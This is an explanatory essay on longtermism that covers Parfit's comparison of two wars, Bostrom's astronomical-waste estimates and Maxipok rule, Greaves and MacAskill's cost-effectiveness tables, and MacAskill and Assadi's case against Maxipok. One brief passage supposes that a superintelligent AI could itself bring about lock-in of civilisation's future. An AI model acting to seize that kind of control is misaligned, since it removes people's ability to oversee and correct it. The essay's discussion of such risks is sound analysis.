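# Does the long-term future depend on decisions made now? The argument from astronomical stakes and its critics

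## The question and the ideas it rests on

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. The long-term future runs from about a thousand years ahead to the end of any civilisation that began on Earth. Political debate seldom looks that far ahead, and even climate policy mostly stops at the end of the century. In *Essays on Longtermism*, a volume by both supporters and critics, Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) contrast this ordinary long-range planning with the idea that the right choice today may depend on effects thousands or even millions of years away. "Strong" longtermism goes further, holding that effects on the long-term future are the most important feature of our most important decisions.

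Much of the reasoning goes back to a comparison that the British philosopher Derek Parfit made in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the largest difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he believed the difference between killing 99% and killing everyone was "very much greater". His reason was that killing everyone would end a very long future that a war with survivors might leave open. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If that billion years were a single day, five thousand years of recorded history would take up less than half a second.

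Parfit expected two different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the sum of happiness, would agree because of all the happiness that extinction would prevent. People who care little about that sum but a great deal about science, art and progress towards a just world community would agree because the highest achievements in these areas probably lie in later centuries.

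The comparison assumes that the survivors recover. One per cent of today's population is about 80 million people, and if they never rebuilt anything like a civilisation, the two wars would be much closer in badness. Parfit did not put a number on the difference. Rendall cites an estimate that the total war would be "something like a million times worse", but any such figure depends on how many people would otherwise have lived.

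Parfit (2011) later wrote in *On What Matters* that "we live during the hinge of history." The world had never changed so fast as in the last two centuries, he wrote, and people would soon have even greater powers to transform their surroundings, themselves and their successors. If they used those powers wisely for a few centuries, humanity would survive its "most dangerous and decisive period", and its descendants could spread through the galaxy. The philosopher William MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, points out that Parfit's books assert this without arguing for it. He found one argument in a talk Parfit gave in Oxford in 2015, which was that people who had settled other planets would be safe from a disaster such as a large asteroid, so the dangerous time is the time before settlement. But asteroids threatened people just as much ten thousand years ago, so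 the argument picks out the present only if new technology has added dangers of its own or has brought settlement within reach.

### Expected value and lasting change

Nobody knows whether humanity will last another billion years, so longtermists work with expected value. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) give the example of a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300. Its expected value is 0.01 × £300, or £3.

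They treat the future population in the same way. Suppose that humanity has a 0.1% chance of lasting until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, a billion years from now, and that ten billion people live in each century. A billion years is ten million centuries, so that future would contain 10<sup>17</sup> people. One-thousandth of this is 10<sup>14</sup>, or a hundred trillion, which is more than 10,000 times the number of people alive today. The hundred trillion is not a forecast, since all of it comes from a future that is given only one chance in a thousand. Greaves and colleagues regard 0.1% as cautious because they think it would be hubristic to be more than 99.9% sure that humanity will not last that long. The figure is a judgement about what it is reasonable to doubt and is not based on any record of comparable civilisations.

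An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another event that permanently destroys most of the value the future could have had. Existential risk is the probability of such a catastrophe, usually stated per century. A trajectory change is a lasting change in how good the future is, given that no existential catastrophe occurs. Lock-in is an event that greatly narrows the range of outcomes for some feature of civilisation, such as its values or its rulers, and makes any later departure from that range very unlikely.

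Lock-in can lead to an existential catastrophe or a trajectory change, depending on how much of the future's value is lost. *Longtermism*, an introduction by the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, gives the example of a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and uses advanced technology to stay in power indefinitely. If its rule destroyed most of the future's potential value, that would be an existential catastrophe even though billions of people were still alive. A milder but equally durable regime would be a trajectory change.

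### How large the future could be

The estimates differ by many orders of magnitude, mainly because they make different assumptions about where people will live. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) start with the lifespan of a typical mammal species, which would give humanity more than 200,000 years left. At ten billion people per century, that is 20 trillion people. The billion-year figure assumes that people survive for as long as the planet can support them. 80,000 Hours more cautiously assumes 500 million years and eight billion people per century, which gives forty quadrillion people (4 × 10<sup>16</sup>).

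Halving the habitable period therefore changes little. The chance that humanity will use it matters far more. More than 99% of the species that have lived on Earth have died out, many of them within a few million years. Human beings may be an exception because only they could deflect an asteroid, but they are also the only species that could build a nuclear weapon.

Settlement beyond the solar system would raise the numbers again. The Milky Way has at least a hundred billion stars (Greaves and colleagues use 250 billion), and some of them will burn for trillions of years. Anyone who counts them as part of humanity's future is assuming that people, or whatever succeeds them, can cross interstellar space and survive when they arrive.

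The largest commonly used figure is about 10<sup>22</sup> star systems within reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, works out what "within reach" could mean. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, a light signal sent today will never reach galaxies that are now more than 16.5 billion light years away. About 20 billion galaxies lie within that distance, less than 5% of those that astronomers can currently observe, and they contain between 10<sup>21</sup> and 10<sup>23</sup> stars. So 10<sup>22</sup> is a fair middle value in a range that spans a factor of a hundred.

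It is also an upper limit. It assumes that spacecraft travel at close to the speed of light. At a tenth of that speed they could travel only a tenth as far in every direction and reach a thousandth of the matter, which leaves 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> stars. It also assumes that the density of dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, stays constant, as in the standard model of cosmology. It leaves out any other civilisation that might already occupy part of the region. The spacecraft would also have to last a very long time, because even at the speed of light the nearer half of those galaxies would take 30 billion years to reach.

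Ord finds that about three galaxies become unreachable every year. That is only one part in five billion of those within reach, so delaying expansion into space by a million years would lose about 0.02% of them. The delay would be worthwhile if a safer or better start improved the outcome by even that much. The size of the universe therefore gives almost no reason to hurry. Any urgency has to come from the possibility that something will go permanently wrong before expansion begins.

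These numbers matter morally only if people who live later count. Barrett and Schmidt, in *Longtermist political philosophy*, note that most people accept that future generations' interests matter but disagree about how far ahead the obligation reaches. Greaves and colleagues see no point at which it stops. They say that, given a choice between saving one person from torture in ten years and two people from torture in a hundred years, one should save the two. Economists have a reason to value a pound today above a pound in ten years, since people expect to be richer by then and will need it less, but that reason doesn't apply to pain, which hurts just as much if the victim is born later.

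Caring equally about everyone who will live does not settle whether it would be a loss if future people never existed. On what philosophers call a person-affecting view, people should make lives good but need not create more good lives. Extinction would then be bad for those it killed, but the billion years without people afterwards would add little to the harm. Greaves and colleagues answer that even someone with this view should care about the long term, because people can also affect what kind of world their descendants live in. The case then rests on trajectory changes and lock-in rather than on the number of future lives lost, which was the basis of Parfit's comparison of two wars.

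### Five claims

Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, set out what they call the standard argument. New technologies such as nuclear weapons, biotechnology and AI have raised existential risk to a worrying level. Society could reduce that risk considerably through measures such as safety research, preparation for pandemics and efforts to avoid war between great powers. A typical lower-end estimate of the expected number of future lives is 10<sup>16</sup>, and ten billion births in the coming century would be a millionth of that. Even a tiny reduction in risk is therefore worth more, in expectation, than anything whose benefits end within a hundred years.

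For this reasoning to work, five claims have to hold:

1. The future could be vast.
2. Something that happens soon could change it permanently.
3. People alive now can shift the odds of its happening.
4. They can tell in which direction they are shifting them.
5. Expected gains of this kind should guide what they do.

Most events do not have permanent effects. Greaves and colleagues explain how some could by comparing the world to a golf ball on a windy green. While the ball is on the grass, the wind keeps moving it, so one more push makes no difference to where it will be in an hour. If it drops into the hole, it stays there. Extinction is the clearest example of such a hole, because humanity is very unlikely to evolve a second time.

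People might also be able to change the level of existential risk without knowing how to lower it. For example, faster economic growth might get humanity through a dangerous period sooner, but it might also bring very powerful AI sooner, when the governments and companies controlling it have worse values than they would have had later. Greaves and Tarsney consider both effects and find it unclear whether growth raises or lowers existential risk on balance.

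Supporters of the argument disagree about which permanent change matters most, extinction or a bad turn in a civilisation that survives. Each critic tends to attack only one of the argument's claims. Some think the present is probably not special, so they deny that people now can shift the odds more than people at other times can. Others expect high risk to continue century after century, so that a civilisation that escapes one disaster will soon meet another, and they deny that the future is vast in expectation. The cluelessness objection is that nobody has a reasonable basis for judging whether an action's total effects are good or bad, so people cannot tell which way they are shifting the odds. The washing-out objection is that an action's effects fade until they make no expected difference to the distant future, which would mean that people cannot shift the odds at all. Other critics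 accept the arithmetic but deny that it should guide anyone's choices. They object to fanaticism, the view that even the tiniest chance of an enormous good is better than a certain, substantial good if the prize is large enough.

Even if all five claims are true, the conclusion may be more modest than it sounds. Greaves and Tarsney argue that the standard argument directly supports only a "minimal" longtermism, on which philanthropists, some policymakers and talented people choosing a career should direct far more resources to the risks from new technology. That might take less than 2% of world economic output, after which further spending could do more good elsewhere. Most everyday decisions would stay the same. On an "expansive" longtermism, effects on the far future determine the value of nearly every choice, and would still do so even if more than half of world output went to improving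 the far future. This view needs further arguments, which they find much more speculative.

Talk of a hinge tends to hide the difference between how much value lies ahead and how much influence people now have over it compared with everyone who could act at some other time. Many who accept that the future is important, including MacAskill, doubt that people now have unusual influence over it. He defines influentialness as how much expected good a unit of resources can do if someone spends it directly at a given time. This depends partly on knowledge, so a hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole course of history, but had no means of finding this out, would have lived at a pivotal moment without being influential in MacAskill's sense. High risk is also not enough to make a time unusually influential if nobody can reduce the risk or if later centuries will be more dangerous still.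 A reader could therefore agree with Parfit about the two wars, doubt that this is the hinge of history, and save money for people in the twenty-third century who may know better how to spend it.

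## The case that preventing extinction outweighs almost everything else

In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) supplied the numbers that Parfit's comparison lacked, although he began with a different problem, what is lost by delaying space settlement. Stars give off energy that nobody uses. An advanced civilisation could use it to support people with good lives, so each year of delay means losing all the lives that settlers would have lived in that year.

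To estimate the loss, Bostrom took the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies to which the Milky Way belongs, and assumed that it contains 10<sup>13</sup> stars. He kept to this small part of the universe because the larger the region, the likelier it is that some other civilisation will reach part of it first. With technology that engineers have only outlined, a structure around one star might perform 10<sup>42</sup> computing operations per second. A human brain performs perhaps 10<sup>17</sup>. If a simulated brain has experiences as a living one does, the sum is:

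- minds per star: 10<sup>42</sup> ÷ 10<sup>17</sup> = 10<sup>25</sup>
- minds in the supercluster: 10<sup>25</sup> × 10<sup>13</sup> = 10<sup>38</sup>

If each mind lives for about a century, a century of delay loses 10<sup>38</sup> lives. A century has about three billion seconds, so each second of delay loses about 3 × 10<sup>28</sup> lives, which Bostrom rounds to 10<sup>29</sup>.

For his second estimate, he counts biological people instead of simulated minds. He supposes that 10<sup>10</sup> people could live around an average star, slightly more than the Earth's present population. The supercluster would then hold 10<sup>23</sup> people at any one time. Dividing by three billion seconds gives a loss of more than 10<sup>13</sup> lives, or ten trillion, for every second of delay.

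The two results differ by a factor of 10<sup>15</sup>, entirely because the larger one counts simulated minds instead of people. Bostrom thinks the exact numbers don't matter, only that they are huge. Both results are for a supercluster that settlers have already filled, and neither accounts for the probability that they will fill it.

### Why safety comes before speed

Bostrom argues that preventing existential catastrophe matters more than speeding up technology, even if each second of delay loses ten trillion potential lives. A catastrophe would lose everything that would have followed it. A delay would lose far less, because galaxies last for billions of years and people's actions now are unlikely to shift the date of settlement by more than years or decades.

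Bostrom states the exchange rate between delay and existential risk without showing the calculation, which is short. Suppose the future would last *T* years and each year is worth *v*. A delay of *d* years loses *d* × *v*. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point gains 0.01 × *T* × *v*. The two are equal when *d* = 0.01 × *T*, so if *T* is a billion years, the percentage point is worth ten million years of delay. The value of a year cancels out, so the answer is the same for 10<sup>38</sup> simulated minds as for 10<sup>23</sup> people. If survival is far from certain, the acceptable delay is longer, because delay loses nothing in futures where humanity is already extinct. Starting from a 50% chance of survival, one more percentage point is worth nearly 20 million years. Bostrom concludes that for utilitarians, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and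 four".

The calculation treats every year as equally valuable and the end date as fixed. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord works out what happens when either assumption fails. If something outside human control ends the future, such as the death of the stars, bringing all progress forward by a year removes a year at today's level and adds one at the final level. The gain is the difference in value between those two years. Unlike the gain from reducing risk, it does not grow with the length of the future, but it could still be large. If the last years were ten times as good as the average year, reducing risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of about one million years instead of ten million.

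Speeding up progress looks even worse if progress itself brings extinction nearer, for instance because a fatal technology arrives at a certain stage of development. Advancing progress by a year then skips a year at today's level, which is a loss if life today is good on balance.

Bostrom's exchange rate also assumes that civilisation will last a billion years once the present danger has passed. If similar dangers kept returning, the expected future would be much shorter, and so would the delay worth accepting. He also assumes that future lives would be worth living. He considers this easy to grant, because most people think present lives usually are, and a civilisation that could settle a supercluster could surely provide at least the minimum conditions for a good life. But its rulers might not provide them. If the average future life were bad, the same arithmetic would favour extinction.

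The reachable universe shrinks slowly, which supports putting the prevention of extinction ahead of avoiding delay. Ord calculated that losing 1% of it takes 50 million years, five times the delay that Bostrom would accept to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. *Astronomical waste*, an encyclopaedia entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good as effectively as possible, compares the losses from delay and from existential risk over a decade. Delay might lose a billionth of everything attainable, while a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe loses a thousandth in expectation, a million times more. Bostrom used "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from delay. Many writers now use it for the loss from extinction, which the entry suggests calling "astronomical stakes" instead.

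### Maxipok

Bostrom had already turned the priority into a rule in *Existential Risks* (2002). The rule, Maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. It differs from maximin, the decision theory rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Nobody can rule out extinction completely, so the worst case is much the same whatever people do, and following maximin would mean enjoying the present as if extinction were imminent.

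He offers Maxipok only as a rule of thumb, since people have moral aims other than preventing catastrophe. The rule sorts all futures into two classes, acceptable and catastrophic. *Beyond Existential Risk*, an article from the research organisation Forethought, rejects it, arguing that many other ways of improving the future have comparable expected value.

Bostrom restated the rule in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) and added an estimate that leaves out space settlement and simulated minds. If Earth supported one billion people at a time for a billion years, they would live 10<sup>18</sup> years in total, or 10<sup>16</sup> lives of a hundred years each. Cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point, which is 10<sup>-8</sup>, would then be worth a hundred million lives.

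Bostrom then made the same point with 10<sup>52</sup> simulated lives. Assuming only a 1% chance that this figure is correct, he valued reducing the risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10<sup>20</sup>. A reader who could not reproduce this asked about it in a forum post, *help me understand this expected value calculation*. Bostrom's inputs give 10<sup>52</sup> × 10<sup>-2</sup> × 10<sup>-20</sup> = 10<sup>30</sup>, so the published answer is ten billion times too small. The error doesn't affect his argument, but if an error that large makes no difference, the precise figure adds little support. The more useful test is whether the argument still works if the future is small.

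### Comparing the far future with the best alternative

Greaves and MacAskill go some way towards that test by setting the far future, which for them begins about a hundred years from now, against the best use of the same money today. They call their main thesis axiological strong longtermism (axiology is the theory of what makes outcomes better or worse). It holds that in the most important decisions people face today:

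1. every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future;
2. every option that is near-best overall does much more good in the far future than in the near future.

The argument is about how a society or a philanthropist should spend money that could go to any cause, and what career a person should choose. Its claim is that the available long-term benefits are many times larger than the near-term ones, not that the near-term ones are small.

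The argument needs only one option that would do enough good for the far future. Suppose the most good that a given sum could do in the next century is 1 unit, and the most it could do for the far future, without net harm in the meantime, is 100 units. The best option overall is then worth at least 100 units, so any option within 10% of it must be worth at least 90. At most 1 of those units can come from the near future, so at least 89 must come from the far future. The argument therefore depends on whether the real ratio is anywhere near 100 to 1.

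In "The Case for Strong Longtermism", Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use insecticide-treated bednets as their example of near-term spending. Bednets protect people from malaria and save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. Greaves and MacAskill accept that a more speculative programme might do better, and they leave out any effects of bednets on later centuries.

"The Case for Strong Longtermism" estimates the expected number of future lives using scenarios from the researcher Toby Newberry. A million years on Earth at ten billion people per century gives 10<sup>14</sup> lives, a settled solar system gives 10<sup>27</sup>, and a settled Milky Way gives 10<sup>36</sup>, or 10<sup>45</sup> with digital minds. These numbers are so far apart that the largest scenario a person takes at all seriously determines the average. Even a 0.01% chance that biological people fill the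 Milky Way adds 10<sup>32</sup> lives to the expected total, whereas a 50% chance of no future at all only halves it.

Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of the expected number of future lives is 10<sup>24</sup>. A one-in-a-thousand chance of filling the solar system would be enough to produce that figure. They also use a low estimate of 10<sup>18</sup> and a "restricted" one of 10<sup>14</sup>, which assumes no space settlement and no digital minds, so that their case doesn't rest entirely on small chances of speculative futures.

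Money spent now must also make a difference that lasts. A persistent state is one the world tends to stay in once it gets there. An action has lasting expected effects if the world could soon settle into one of two such states, one is better than the other, and the action changes the odds of reaching the better one. Extinction and survival are one such pair, although survival is less persistent, since humanity could escape one danger and still die out from the next.

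Artificial superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds people at almost every intellectual task, could create another pair of possible futures. The system, or a dictator who controlled it, might bring about lock-in. Either future could have a large population, so the difference people can make is in how good those lives are.

### What $100 buys

Asteroid detection shows how the calculation works. NASA's Spaceguard Survey began in 1996, and by 2012 it had cost $71 million and tracked more than 90% of nearby asteroids at least a kilometre across. Greaves and MacAskill put the remaining chance that an asteroid of 10 kilometres or more hits the Earth in the next century at 1 in 150 million. They assume that 1% of such impacts would kill everyone, and that advance warning would reduce that risk by 5%. Multiplying the three figures gives a reduction in extinction risk of 1 in 300 billion, as Thornley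 notes in a *Summary* of the paper. Finding the remaining asteroids might cost $1.2 billion. With 10<sup>24</sup> lives at stake, that comes to about 300,000 expected lives saved per $100.

For pandemics, "The Case for Strong Longtermism" starts from published estimates that put the chance of an extinction-level outbreak this century anywhere from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50. It averages the estimates from the two lower methods to get 1 in 22,000, then assumes that spending $250 billion on health systems would reduce that risk by 1%. For AI, expert surveys tend to put the chance of existential catastrophe between 1% and 10%, and the paper uses 0.1% to be cautious. It estimates that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent at least one in a hundred of these catastrophes.

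Lives saved per $100, on Greaves and MacAskill's estimates:

| Spending | 10<sup>24</sup> future lives | 10<sup>18</sup> future lives | 10<sup>14</sup> future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaceguard Survey (to 2012) | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Health systems, against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
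| Bednets (near-term benefit only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Under the two larger estimates of the future's size, every programme beats bednets, though further asteroid work is only twelve times better under the low estimate. Under the restricted estimate, the case for preventing extinction mostly fails. The Spaceguard Survey was twice as cost-effective as bednets, but NASA has already done that part. Finding the remaining asteroids is about 800 times less cost-effective than bednets, and pandemic spending is slightly less cost-effective. Greaves and MacAskill regard the pandemic figure as especially cautious, because the $250 billion is at the top of the range of expected costs and would pay for general improvements to health care, many of which have little bearing on extinction.

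Only spending on AI still clearly beats bednets, and the authors concede that they have no hard quantitative evidence for their estimate that $1 billion would prevent one catastrophe in a hundred. But the estimate leaves a lot of room for error. With 10<sup>14</sup> future lives and a 0.1% risk, the money would match bednets if it prevented just one catastrophe in 400,000. The case fails by a clear margin if the risk is only 0.001% and the spending removes only 0.001% of it. The authors consider this combination unreasonable but accept that others will disagree.

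An asteroid example from Greaves and colleagues shows how the cost of saving a life by preventing extinction depends on the number of future people. They cite a 2007 estimate that a $20 billion deflection system would halve the chance of an extinction-level impact this century, from one in a million to one in two million. With 10<sup>14</sup> future people, that saves 50 million lives in expectation, at $400 each. If humanity has only 200,000 years left, with 20 trillion future people, the cost rises to $2,000 per life, which is still half the cost of saving a life with bednets. At 100,000 years, the two cost the same. At 10,000 years, deflection costs $40,000 per life, ten times as much as bednets.

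So the search would still beat bednets if the future were one-tenth the size that Greaves and colleagues assumed, but not if it were one-hundredth. A different estimate of the danger changes the answer far more. Greaves and MacAskill's figures for the remaining asteroids give about 9,000 times less protection per dollar, partly because the survey had by then ruled out most of the large ones, and partly because they assume that humanity would survive 99% of the impacts. On their figures, the future would need to hold about 9 × 10<sup>16</sup> people for the search to match bednets. That is nearly as many as would live if humanity lasted the whole billion years on Earth at ten billion people per century, with no discount for the chance of dying out sooner.

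Even if no existing programme passed the test, Greaves and MacAskill think society could fund research to find a better one, or invest the money until an opportunity arose. In 1790 Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia for use over two centuries, and by 1990 the funds had grown to almost $5 million and $2.3 million. A critic who wanted to defeat the case on practical grounds would have to show both that nothing useful is available now and that nothing useful is likely to become available later.

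Their estimates are for the next dollar spent on long-term projects when few others are funding them, as was true in 2021. They say they don't know whether strong longtermism would still hold if a tenth of world output were already going to the best of these projects.

### Which moral assumptions the case needs

Greaves and MacAskill calculate as utilitarians would, adding up everyone's welfare and weighting it by probability, but they argue that their conclusion doesn't depend on most of these assumptions. Giving extra weight to avoiding bad outcomes should strengthen the case, because the programmes in question protect against disasters, and giving extra weight to the worst-off makes little difference. Bostrom also thought that people who care about friendship, character or beauty as well as happiness should reach his conclusion, as long as they don't value a person's welfare less because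 many others exist.

The asteroid and pandemic examples work only if it is good to add happy people to the world and if future lives will be good on balance. As Bostrom recognised, someone who cares only about people now alive would have to weigh safety against speed, because those people also need medical progress to arrive in time. The AI example depends much less on these assumptions, so strong longtermism can be defended without them, but the defence then relies on the authors' least certain estimate.

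Greaves and MacAskill describe the principle that welfare matters equally whenever it occurs as nearly essential to their argument, and write that even a modest discount on later welfare would defeat it. Bostrom thought his conclusion could hold under some discounting, but the amount of delay worth accepting for safety depends heavily on the rate. At a constant rate of 0.1% a year, a billion years of steady value counts for as much as a thousand years at full weight, so cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth ten years of delay instead of ten million. Most moral philosophers reject such discounting. Economists are more divided, and in a survey of specialists on the subject, 38% agreed with a zero rate. Greaves and MacAskill also admit that their case may depend on expected value remaining a good guide when probabilities are tiny.

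None of this shows that anyone has a duty to act. A utilitarian would say that people must always do the most good they can, but many others think there are limits to what morality can demand. Greaves and MacAskill therefore rely on a weaker principle, that people ought to choose one of the best options when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is fairly small and doing so breaks no serious moral rule. Giving to a different charity or choosing a different career usually meets these conditions, but killing people for the sake of later generations does not. They write that even if the French Revolution helped to bring about liberal democracy, that would not justify the guillotine.

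Some philosophers would resist even this weaker principle, because they hold that tiny benefits to each of a vast number of people cannot add up to a duty. Greaves and MacAskill reply that a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could expect to make only a tiny difference to any other person, and yet may have been obliged to fight. The same goes for voting or cutting carbon emissions. But they concede that nobody in these examples gives up the chance to save many identifiable people, which is what moving money from bednets to the far future might require.

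## The case that present choices also decide how good a surviving civilisation will be

Under Bostrom's Maxipok rule, every future that avoids existential catastrophe is equally acceptable. William MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue in *Beyond Existential Risk* (January 2026) that these futures could differ enormously in value, and that people alive now may be able to influence which one comes about.

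They split the value of an action into two parts. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and *K* the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it. The subscript *x* stands for taking the action and *b* for the baseline, in which the person deciding simply wastes the time or money. If a catastrophe leaves a future worth nothing, the gain from acting is *P<sub>x</sub>K<sub>x</sub>* − *P<sub>b</sub>K<sub>b</sub>*, which is the sum of:

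- existential impact: (*P<sub>x</sub>* − *P<sub>b</sub>*) × *K<sub>b</sub>*
- trajectory impact: *P<sub>x</sub>* × (*K<sub>x</sub>* − *K<sub>b</sub>*)

Existential impact comes from changing the chance of survival, and trajectory impact from changing what survival is worth. Maxipok counts only existential impact.

### A world government that prevents extinction

MacAskill and Assadi give an example, Strong World Government, in which the two parts pull in opposite directions. Small terrorist groups have acquired bioweapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from these weapons this century from 1% to 0%, but it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making civilisation 5% less valuable at every later time. If the future without this government is worth 1 when humanity survives, then:

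- existential impact: (1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01
- trajectory impact: 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05

The net result is a loss of 0.04, or about 4% of the future's value. Maxipok recommends the world government anyway.

The result depends on the danger lasting only one century. Suppose that without a world government the same weapons posed a 1% risk every century. The chance of surviving five centuries would be 0.99<sup>5</sup>, or 95.1%, almost the same as the 95% of value that the government preserves. If the danger lasted six centuries or more, the government would be the better choice. So the example shows that reducing existential risk can do harm, but a real government that removed a recurring danger might do more good than harm.

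### Are futures either almost worthless or almost perfect?

Maxipok would still be good advice if choices like this never arose. Bostrom wrote that the idea of existential risk is most useful when likely futures fall "relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad. MacAskill and Assadi call the precise version of this claim Dichotomy. Under Dichotomy, nearly all the probability lies in two clusters of futures, one with values close to zero and the other with values close to some very high level, and no action can lead anywhere else. If Dichotomy is true, people can do good only by making the high-value cluster more likely.

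This also requires the differences within each cluster to be very small, which MacAskill and Assadi grant for the sake of argument. The condition is demanding, because even if every surviving future were worth between 90% and 100% of the best one, reliably improving the future from 90% to 95% would do more good than cutting existential risk by one percentage point.

Bostrom expected two clusters because he thought many reasonably good civilisations would eventually reach the best path. On this view, a civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would eventually achieve 90%. MacAskill and Assadi ask why this should happen to a civilisation under an immortal dictator. The dictator might discover what is morally valuable and not care, or might avoid finding out for fear of wanting something different afterwards.

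In a more economic version of the argument, people soon run out of useful ways to spend money on themselves. If moral goals have no such limit, a civilisation with almost unlimited wealth would spend nearly all of it on those goals, even if its members cared about them only slightly. But some selfish desires have no obvious limit either. People might want to live as long as possible, or to collect as many star systems as they can. Their moral goals might also be mistaken, and they might, for example, fill the galaxy with temples to a favourite god.

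One reader who replied to *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper on the EA Forum, thought agreement was more likely than this. The reader argued that people who want to do whatever is right, rather than promote a fixed cause such as helping chickens, should come to similar conclusions as they share evidence and arguments. Surviving civilisations might then resemble one another, but their shared conclusions could still be wrong. Dichotomy could therefore hold even if every surviving civilisation wasted most of its potential.

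Another defence is that value has an upper limit which most decent societies would approach. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people who have ended war and restored the natural world. They admit that no better future seems to them good enough to justify giving this one up and accepting a 99.9% risk of painless extinction. But the limit has to fall within a narrow range. It must be low enough for most surviving civilisations to come near it, yet high enough that the present world hasn't, because otherwise there would be little to gain from a long future.

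Suffering causes a worse problem. Ten times as many people in agony do seem to make a world about ten times as bad, even if ten times as many happy people don't make it ten times as good. Suppose goodness has a limit near the value of the common-sense utopia and badness has no limit. With about 10<sup>22</sup> star systems within reach, the worst possible future would be more than 10<sup>22</sup> times as bad as the best is good. If the chance of that future were above one in 10<sup>22</sup>, human survival would be bad in expectation, which a supporter of Maxipok can't accept.

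The same forum reader answered that lives worse than death would be rare as long as people were free to end them, except where someone deliberately creates suffering as a threat. That exception is enough to defeat the defence, because the argument requires a probability of only one in 10<sup>22</sup>.

Dichotomy might also hold if the best use of resources is vastly better than almost any other likely use. MacAskill and Assadi call whatever produces the most moral value per unit of resources "valorium". A civilisation that made anything else would be almost worthless compared with one that made valorium. Their precise version requires the other worthwhile uses to average less than a thousandth of the value of the best ones.

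The evidence from human experience is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. In one survey, over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as the next, though a factor of two is far less than a factor of a thousand. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight rise only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus.

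MacAskill and Assadi also ask readers to choose between ten years as good as the best moments of their lives and a gamble with a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best experience possible, and ten neutral years otherwise. They doubt that most people would take the gamble, though anyone who thought the best possible experience was over a thousand times better than those moments should. But human beings did not evolve to be happy, so there may be far better experiences than anyone can now imagine. MacAskill and Assadi remain undecided about the claim as a whole.

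### Divided resources and divided opinions

Even if valorium is a thousand times better than anything else, a surviving civilisation might not use all its resources in the same way. If groups with different values divide up space, and one that makes valorium gets 30% of the stars, the future is about 30% as valuable as the best possible one. The total varies with that group's share, so it can fall anywhere between the two clusters. MacAskill and Assadi regard this as a strong objection to Dichotomy, whichever way its supporters defend it.

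The reader who expected moral agreement thought division could have the opposite effect, because the good and bad groups would average out if there were a vast number of them. Most surviving futures would then have similar total value, and nobody could do much to change it. But averaging cancels out only differences that arise independently in each group, not a mistake they all inherited, such as a law treating conscious digital minds as property that was made before the groups separated.

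MacAskill and Assadi add that nobody should be confident about any of this. Someone unsure whether Dichotomy is true should combine the two-cluster picture with others, which leaves plenty of probability between the clusters. They concede that this argument fails if the best futures would be much better with Dichotomy true than with it false, because the case where it is true would then dominate the expected value. But philosophers have no agreed way to compare amounts of value across moral theories, and the methods that favour Dichotomy would also give increasing weight to increasingly extreme theories.

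### How far short a surviving civilisation might fall

In *Better Futures*, a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse and Philip Trammell, MacAskill (2025) treats the value of the future as the product of two factors, *S* × *F*. *S*, for surviving, is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. *F*, for flourishing, is the expected value of the future if that loss is avoided, as a percentage of the value of a "best feasible" future, which only one in ten thousand possible futures would surpass.

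His main example has an 80% chance of survival and a future worth 10% of the best. Removing all the risk would gain 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best feasible future. Making every surviving future as good as the best would gain 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising *F* from 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as removing the risk entirely. Other starting points give very different ratios:

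| Chance of survival | Value if humanity survives | Gain from certain survival | Gain from the best quality | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 17.5% | 32.5% | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 2% | 72% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25% | 90.25% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01% | 98.01% | 9,801 |

The ratios compare the sizes of two problems but don't measure how much of either anyone can solve. MacAskill calls this the strongest argument against his view, and concludes only that improving surviving futures is roughly as high a priority as ensuring survival.

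The larger ratios all depend on *F* being low. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure value by comparing gambles, so an *F* of 10% means that a typical surviving future, if guaranteed, is only as good as a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. They acknowledge that such trade-offs are unintuitive, and add that hoping a gamble happens is different from having the right to impose it on others. Anyone who finds 10% far too low will reach a different conclusion. If *F* were 90% and the chance of survival still 80%, making survival certain would add 18 percentage points of expected value, while raising *F* to 100% would add only 8.

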